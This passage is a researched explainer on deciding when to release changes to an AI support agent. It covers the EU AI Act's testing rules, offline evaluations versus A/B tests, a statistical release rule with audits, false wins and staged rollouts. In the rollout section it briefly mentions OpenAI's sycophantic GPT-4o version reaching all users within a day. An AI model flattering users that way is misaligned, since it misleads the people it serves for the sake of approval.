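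The European Union's AI Act restricts live tests of AI systems it treats as high-risk, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and grading students. Under Articles 60 and 61, a developer testing such a system in real conditions before putting it on the market must get the national authority to approve its test plan. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible and the test doesn't harm the people involved.

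The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these testing rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest, but not the testing rules, which are in a different chapter. The testing rules would cover a shop testing a new agent that ranks job applicants. They don't cover an ordinary A/B test of the shop's support agent, so the shop has to decide for itself what to tell its customers.

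## From evidence to a decision to release

A team that has scored a change offline, and perhaps tried it on some customers, still has to decide whether to release it. Practitioners disagree about which evidence should be decisive, though many recommend both offline scores and results from live experiments.

### Where practitioners disagree

Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents, published in January 2026, recommends writing test cases early in development, running them on every change, and adding A/B tests for significant changes once there is enough traffic. A team with a test set can upgrade to a better model in days, while teams without one face weeks of testing.

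hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, starts a step earlier. Someone who knows the users reads about 100 varied records of the agent's work and notes whatever went wrong, and the team then decides which failures deserve a test. Husain and Shankar have spent 60 to 80 percent of development time on this reading and on evaluation. They count live experiments as one kind of evaluation.

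Specialists in experiments tend to base the final decision on live results. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, call controlled experiments the gold standard for causal claims. Similarly, Meta uses its offline predictions mainly to choose what to test live.

In May 2026, Spotify recommended using test sets to discard weak candidates, then experiments to decide among the rest. Only about 12 percent of its A/B tests end with an improvement being released. Its teams also roll back about 42 percent of launched experiments because a secondary measure, such as crash rate or session length, got worse. No offline test had detected those problems. Lucht (2025) recommends the same order in *From evals to experiments*.

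Li and Goyal (2025), in *A/B testing can't keep up with AI*, advise teams to replace A/B tests with offline evaluation wherever they can. They argue that A/B testing suits products whose variants are expensive to build, whereas AI can now produce dozens of variants, more than a team could test on users one by one. Their company, Braintrust, sells evaluation software.

Raindrop's *Thoughts on Evals* takes the other side and recommends keeping about 100 cases to catch known faults, releasing each change to a small sample of users and watching what happens. It argues that test sets become collections of problems the team already knows about, while users ask for things nobody imagined. It adds that an agent that adapts to a million individual users would need a separate test set for each. Raindrop sells monitoring software, and the author acknowledges the incentive. The company also relies on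 test sets for its own product.

Raindrop's argument about unknown problems is sound, since a list of cases can't reveal a kind of request that nobody put on it. Its claim that A/B tests give results within hours is true only for large effects or very busy products. If 1 percent of users get the new version and the share of them who are frustrated rises from 10 to 11 percent, the team needs about 7,700 conversations with the new version to detect the rise, or about 770,000 across both versions. Monitoring also finds a fault only after a user has encountered it.

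According to LangWatch's *Are evals dead?*, sceptics mainly cite Claude Code and other programming agents, which they say have no written test sets. Anthropic's guide confirms that Claude Code began with quick changes based on feedback from employees and users. The team later added tests, first for narrow behaviours such as concision and file edits, then for habits such as over-engineering. So the example is better evidence for starting without a test set than for never adding one. Programmers who build a programming agent can also use it all day in their own work, whereas the shop's engineers rarely need to ask their agent for a refund.

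Two conference talks take positions in between. In *Malleable Evals*, Koc (2026) objects to fixed tests for agents that keep changing and prefers tests drawn from records of real use. In *Evals Are Broken, Use Them Anyway*, Khan (2026) warns that agents with similar scores can behave very differently, but still recommends testing them.

### Why a reliable judge is not enough

In Spotify's sequence, every promising change goes to an experiment. Schultzberg's post *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* explains that skipping the experiment for some changes is appealing because offline tests take hours, while experiments often take days or weeks. The longer paper behind the post works out what a team would have to know to skip experiments safely.

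Teams usually validate an LLM judge by checking that it agrees with people about individual replies, and they may also check that it ranks models as people do. Neither check measures how a change affects users. Suppose a new prompt makes the shop's replies more thorough. The judge and the human graders agree perfectly that the new replies are better, but customers stop reading halfway and ask for a member of staff.

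A link between scores and outcomes among individual customers isn't enough either. Schultzberg proves this with changes like the following four:

| Change | Effect on score | Live effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −1 |

Within each experiment, the score can account for the whole difference between the arms. Higher-scoring replies help customers in experiments A and C but deter them in B and D. So if a fifth change raises the score by 2 points, the team cannot tell from that increase whether the change will help customers.

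The team needs trial-level surrogacy, meaning that offline effects predict live effects across comparable changes. Its strength is measured by *R*², the share of the variation in true live effects explained by a straight-line prediction from the true offline effects. The team can estimate *R*² only from past changes that it measured both offline and live.

### Removing the noise from past results

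Noise in the offline and live estimates makes the relationship between the true effects look weaker than it is, as in the shop's case earlier. In Schultzberg's worked example, a company has records of 200 past changes to a support agent. The true effects of these changes have a standard deviation of 2 points offline and 0.3 points live. The standard error of each estimate is 1 point offline and 0.3 points live. By the formulas used for the shop, reaching that precision requires about 2,100 paired test cases and 47,000 users per arm.

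The variance of the offline estimates is 2² + 1², or 5, of which real differences between changes make up 4/5, or 0.8. For the live estimates the share is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 0.5. If the true *R*² is 0.60, the company will therefore see about

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.24

and may conclude that its test set is nearly useless.

The correction subtracts the known noise variance from each observed variance before computing *R*². If the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, noise doesn't change the covariance, which measures how the two effects move together. Dividing the squared covariance, 0.216, by the product of the observed variances gives an *R*² of 0.216/(5 × 0.18) = 0.24. Using the corrected variances gives 0.216/(4 × 0.09) = 0.60.

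The corrected estimate is about right on average, but it is still rough. In simulations with 200 past changes, as much noise as real variation in each measurement, and a true *R*² of 0.5, it was typically off by about 0.17. At one experiment every three weeks, the quiet shop would need more than 11 years to collect 200 results.

The correction also fails if the two errors are correlated. Suppose a team's judge scores the same live conversations that the experiment measures. If one arm happens to get easier customers, both its score and its resolution rate rise. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two errors, Schultzberg's estimate of *R*² rises from about 0.6 to 0.86.

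Old records can also mislead if a team ran experiments only on changes that had already passed an offline check, because those records cover a narrow range of scores. Subtracting the usual amount of noise can then remove more variation than the data contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the estimate came out as a perfect 1. A team that knows the old rule for choosing changes can correct for its effect.

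### Release, test or reject

Given the corrected figures, the team can predict the live effect of a new change from its offline difference, *x*. The prediction is

*m* + *b*(*x* − *s*)

where *s* and *m* are the average offline and live effects of past changes. The slope *b* is the covariance divided by the variance of offline estimates, including the noise in the new one. The true live effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation *w*.

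The rule limits the risk of a wrong decision to a level the team chooses, such as 10 percent:

- release if *x* ≥ *s* + (1.28*w* − *m*)/*b*
- reject if *x* ≤ *s* − (1.28*w* + *m*)/*b*
- otherwise, run a live experiment

The number 1.28 appears because a normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below its average 10 percent of the time. The formulas assume that true effects are normally distributed and that better offline results go with better live results.

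In the worked example, *s* is 0.5 points, *m* is 0.05, *b* is about 0.093 and *w* is about 0.216. The company releases a change that gains at least 2.94 points offline and rejects one that loses at least 3.02. A change that gains exactly 2.94 points offline has a predicted live gain of 0.28 points and a 10 percent chance of having no effect or doing harm.

About 14 percent of changes clear the upper threshold and 6 percent fall below the lower one, so the remaining 80 percent still need an experiment. In the example, 43 percent of all changes fail to help users, compared with about 5 percent of those released under the rule, because most released changes are well past the upper threshold.

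A noisier test set saves fewer experiments. With the shop's 500 paired cases, the standard error is 2.05 points and the threshold for release rises to about 5.3 points. Fewer than 5 percent of changes would reach it and about 1 percent would be bad enough to reject, so the shop would still have to run experiments on the other 94 percent.

A team also has to estimate *s*, *m*, *b* and *w* from limited records. Schultzberg simulated this with a risk limit of 5 percent. With 200 past changes, the average share of bad releases was 3 percent, but the rule exceeded the limit in 13 percent of the simulated histories. A team can also use up the safety margin by revising a prompt until it just clears the threshold, because changes near the threshold are the riskiest.

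The rule also depends on comparing changes of the same kind. Pooling prompt edits with model changes can hide a real relationship, as in the earlier example of six changes, or create a false one. Suppose new models usually improve both the score and the live result, while prompt edits usually improve neither. The pooled data will show a strong relationship even if the score does not predict which prompt or model is best. Schultzberg constructs a case with an *R*² of 0.81 overall and zero within each group. A team therefore has to define its groups before it looks at the relationship.

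Hidden groups are harder to handle. When a fifth of the simulated changes followed a different, weaker relationship, the estimate of overall *R*² was almost right, but 26 percent of releases were bad when the maximum was supposed to be 10 percent.

### A test on headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline changes, each from a separate Upworthy experiment. GPT-4o mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it described what readers would get. The live outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

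Both measurements were fairly precise, and noise reduced any measured relationship by only about a third. Even after correcting for this noise, *R*² was 0.023. With a risk limit of 10 percent, the rule required a headline's rating to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it released nothing and sent every change to an experiment.

The judge rated clarity, but a headline can attract clicks by withholding the point of the story. The low *R*² therefore applies only to this score and this outcome, and a judge asked to predict clicks might do better. The test shows that the rule can detect an uninformative score and fall back on experiments, but not how well it would work with a good score, because no change was released. There were only 9 to 27 changes of each kind, too few to rule out a useful relationship between score and clicks for one kind of headline.

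### Why the rule needs audits

Once a company uses such a rule, it stops collecting the evidence that could prove the rule wrong. In the support-agent example, the company now runs experiments only on changes that score between −3.02 and 2.94. If engineers learn to write prompts that raise the judge's scores without helping customers, the harm will come from changes that score above 2.94, which the company doesn't test.

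Schultzberg simulated this failure by making offline gains beyond 2 points worsen the live result after a certain date. With 150 candidates in each period, the simulated company released about 19 without an experiment, and about 6 of those failed to help, three times the promised maximum. A statistical check of the ordinary experiments detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulations.

The remedy is to audit the rule by running experiments on a random sample of the changes that pass it. When the simulated company audited 40 percent of these changes, it detected the failure in 96 percent of simulations, usually within three or four periods. Auditing reduced the number of bad releases after the failure began from 59 to 23. An audit needn't delay a release, because the company can give most users the new version and keep a small random group on the old one.

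Before the failure, the rule saves the company about 29 of every 150 experiments, but the audits add back about 8. A small company gains less. Releases in the example should improve the live result by 0.38 points on average. The quiet shop's standard error is 1.45 points, so it would need more than 100 audits to distinguish that gain from zero.

### How many winning experiments are false

Live experiments make mistakes too, and a significant win is less convincing when few ideas work. If 100 of 1,000 ideas truly help and the other 900 do nothing, experiments with 80 percent power will find 80 real improvements and about 22 false ones, so about 22 percent of the winners are false. Kohavi and colleagues calculate this share for the success rates that several companies have reported:

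| Source of success rate | Ideas that help | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

The last column is closest to the quiet shop's situation. If one idea in ten adds 1 point and the rest have no effect, an experiment with 2,000 users per arm has only about 10 percent power to detect that gain, and roughly seven in ten of the shop's significant wins will be false.

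In the example of 1,000 ideas, tightening the significance threshold from 5 to 1 percent would reduce the share of wins that are false from 22 to about 5 percent, but keeping 80 percent power would take about 50 percent more users. Kohavi explains in a comment on the paper that Airbnb's search team used the 1 percent threshold and repeated any experiment with a *p*-value between 1 and 10 percent.

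A moderately good test set also helps, which is the best argument for Spotify's sequence. Suppose the test set lets through 80 of the 100 good ideas and 320 of the other 900. The company now runs 400 experiments instead of 1,000, and one in five of the ideas it tests is good. It finds 64 real improvements and 8 false ones, so the false share falls to 11 percent. However, it misses 16 real improvements that it would have found by testing all 1,000 ideas.

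Small experiments also exaggerate the gains from winning changes, sometimes by a lot. A study of 919 website visits reported that rounding the corners of buttons increased clicks by 55 percent. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three websites with about 2 to 3 million users each. The estimated gains were 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 percent, and none was statistically significant.

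### Many small experiments or a few large ones

A company with limited traffic can test a few ideas precisely or many ideas roughly. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, an early version of *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, show that the better choice depends on how the ideas' true effects are distributed. The tails are the extremes of that distribution, and they are fat if a few ideas are far better than the rest.

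Suppose a shop has 40,000 customers for experiments. It can run one experiment with 20,000 per arm or ten with 2,000 per arm, and it releases only significant winners. Assume first that 2 percent of its ideas add 10 points and the others do nothing. An experiment with 2,000 per arm will almost certainly detect a 10-point gain, so ten small experiments have an expected gain of 2 points, compared with 0.2 for one large experiment. Testing more ideas helps more here than measuring each one more precisely.

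In the second case, one idea in ten adds half a point and the other nine subtract half a point. Ten small experiments lose about 0.02 points on average, because enough harmful ideas pass to outweigh the good ones. One large experiment with 40,000 customers gains only about 0.01 points.

*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) summarises the mathematical result that it is best to divide users equally among all the ideas when the tails are fat enough, and to put them all into one experiment when the tails are thin and there are few enough users. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (2026) instead divides traffic to limit each experiment's chance of missing a real effect.

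The distribution of gains from ideas tested at Bing had very fat tails. Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes Azevedo and colleagues' finding that the top 2 percent of ideas produced 74.8 percent of past gains. Azevedo and colleagues also recommend shrinking weak results heavily towards zero, because most are due to luck.

A few hundred customers per experiment are too few for the shop to copy Bing. In their paper on buttons, Kohavi and colleagues note that effects in thousands of Bing experiments rarely exceeded 0.3 percent. If the shop's best ideas had relative effects of that size, they would raise a 70 percent resolution rate by 0.21 points, which takes about 750,000 users per arm to detect. Many small experiments make more sense early on, when a new tool can raise an agent's resolution rate by 10 points.

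### Replacing the model with a cheaper one

Sometimes the team wants to switch to a cheaper or faster model and needs to know that the results won't get much worse. The non-inferiority test described earlier for guardrail metrics suits this decision. The largest loss the team would accept is called the margin.

The saving helps set the margin. Suppose the new model saves 20 cents per conversation, and each unresolved conversation costs the shop 5 dollars in staff time. The switch breaks even if the resolution rate falls by 0.20/5, or 4 percentage points. Unhappy customers have other costs, so the shop might choose a margin of 2 points.

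If the two models are equally good, the experiment needs about 8,200 users per arm for an 80 percent chance of passing, which the quiet shop would take about 12 weeks to collect. If the cheaper model is truly 1 point worse, it is still within the margin, but showing this takes four times as many users. A statistically significant loss of 1 point, with an interval from −1.5 to −0.5, would pass the test, while a result with an interval from −3 to 3 would fail.

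GitHub used similar reasoning offline for its secret-scanning system. The engineers wanted fewer false alarms, but the system could also suppress warnings about real passwords and keys. They set a limit in advance on how far the share of real secrets caught could fall, then chose the configuration that removed the most false alarms within that limit. It produced 95 percent fewer false alarms on the test set, which GitHub treated as a reason to begin live experiments.

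Schultzberg's rule can include a margin, subtracted inside the bracket of the release formula. In the support-agent example, accepting a live loss of up to 0.3 points lowers the offline threshold from a gain of 2.94 points to a loss of 0.28 points. The calculation would have to use past model changes, since a relationship learned from prompt edits may not apply to a change of model.

Small losses can add up to a large decline even when each new version passes a non-inferiority test. A team that replaces its agent five times, with a margin of 2 points each time, could lose 10 points without failing a test. It can avoid this by comparing every new version with the same original version, or by setting a limit on the total loss it will accept across releases.

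### Releasing in stages

In a staged rollout, the team first gives the new version to a small share of users, then increases the share as long as the results remain acceptable. This limits the damage from a bad release and gives the team time to notice problems.

Suppose the busy shop has 200,000 conversations a day and starts by sending 1 percent of them to the new version. If wrong refunds rise from 1 to 2 percent of conversations, the shop needs about 1,500 conversations with the new version to detect the change, so it will probably see it on the first day. Detecting a 1-point fall in the resolution rate takes about 17,000 conversations, which is more than a week of traffic at 1 percent but less than a day at 10 percent. It therefore makes sense to look for crashes and serious mistakes in the first stage and smaller losses in later ones.

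Each stage of a rollout has to last long enough for harm to appear. The shop needs seven days after a conversation to judge whether it was resolved, so a rollout that goes from 1 to 100 percent in two days finishes before the first results arrive. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o reached everyone a day after the release began. A staged rollout also helps less if the damage is permanent, because the shop can restore an old prompt but may not recover a refund paid to a thief.

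Changing each version's share of conversations during the experiment can distort the comparison. Suppose both versions resolve 70 percent of conversations on Friday and 60 percent on Saturday, when the staff are away. The shop has 10,000 conversations each day and sends 1 percent of them to the new version on Friday and 50 percent on Saturday. Over the two days, the new version resolves 60.2 percent of its conversations and the old one 66.6 percent. The versions are equally good, but the new one looks worse because nearly all of its conversations took place on Saturday. The team should compare the versions within each day and then average the daily differences.

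### Matching the evidence to the change

The amount of evidence worth collecting depends on what a mistake would cost. If the quiet shop wrongly releases a prompt that lowers the resolution rate by 1 point, two more conversations a day go unresolved, which costs 10 dollars a day in staff time. That loss doesn't justify an 11-month experiment, so the shop can release a prompt if the offline result looks favourable and nothing alarming appears in the cases that changed. At 200,000 conversations a day, the same mistake costs 10,000 dollars a day, and an experiment that detects it within a day is worth running.

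The comparison is different when one conversation can do serious harm. Even a shop with few customers can pay a large refund to a thief, and both shops should find out how often that happens before they run a live experiment.

| Change | Main risk | Evidence with 2,000 users per arm | Evidence with 500,000 users per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for a known fault | Something else breaks | Repeated runs of the failed case in several wordings, and the full test set | The same, then a staged rollout |
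| Small prompt edit | A small loss that nobody notices | Both versions on the same cases, and a reading of the cases that changed | A live experiment, or a release rule with random audits |
| New tool for 2 percent of conversations | Worse results in those conversations | Extra test cases of that kind | A live comparison of the affected users |
| Cheaper model | A loss that outweighs the saving | A paired offline test with a margin, then a slow rollout | A live non-inferiority test |
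| New main model or tone | Harm that no score measures | The test set, expert testers and a slow rollout | The same, with a live experiment, guardrail metrics and a holdout group |
| Permission to take irreversible actions | Rare but severe harm | Limits in code, hostile test cases and human approval | The same, with a count of blocked attempts during a staged rollout |
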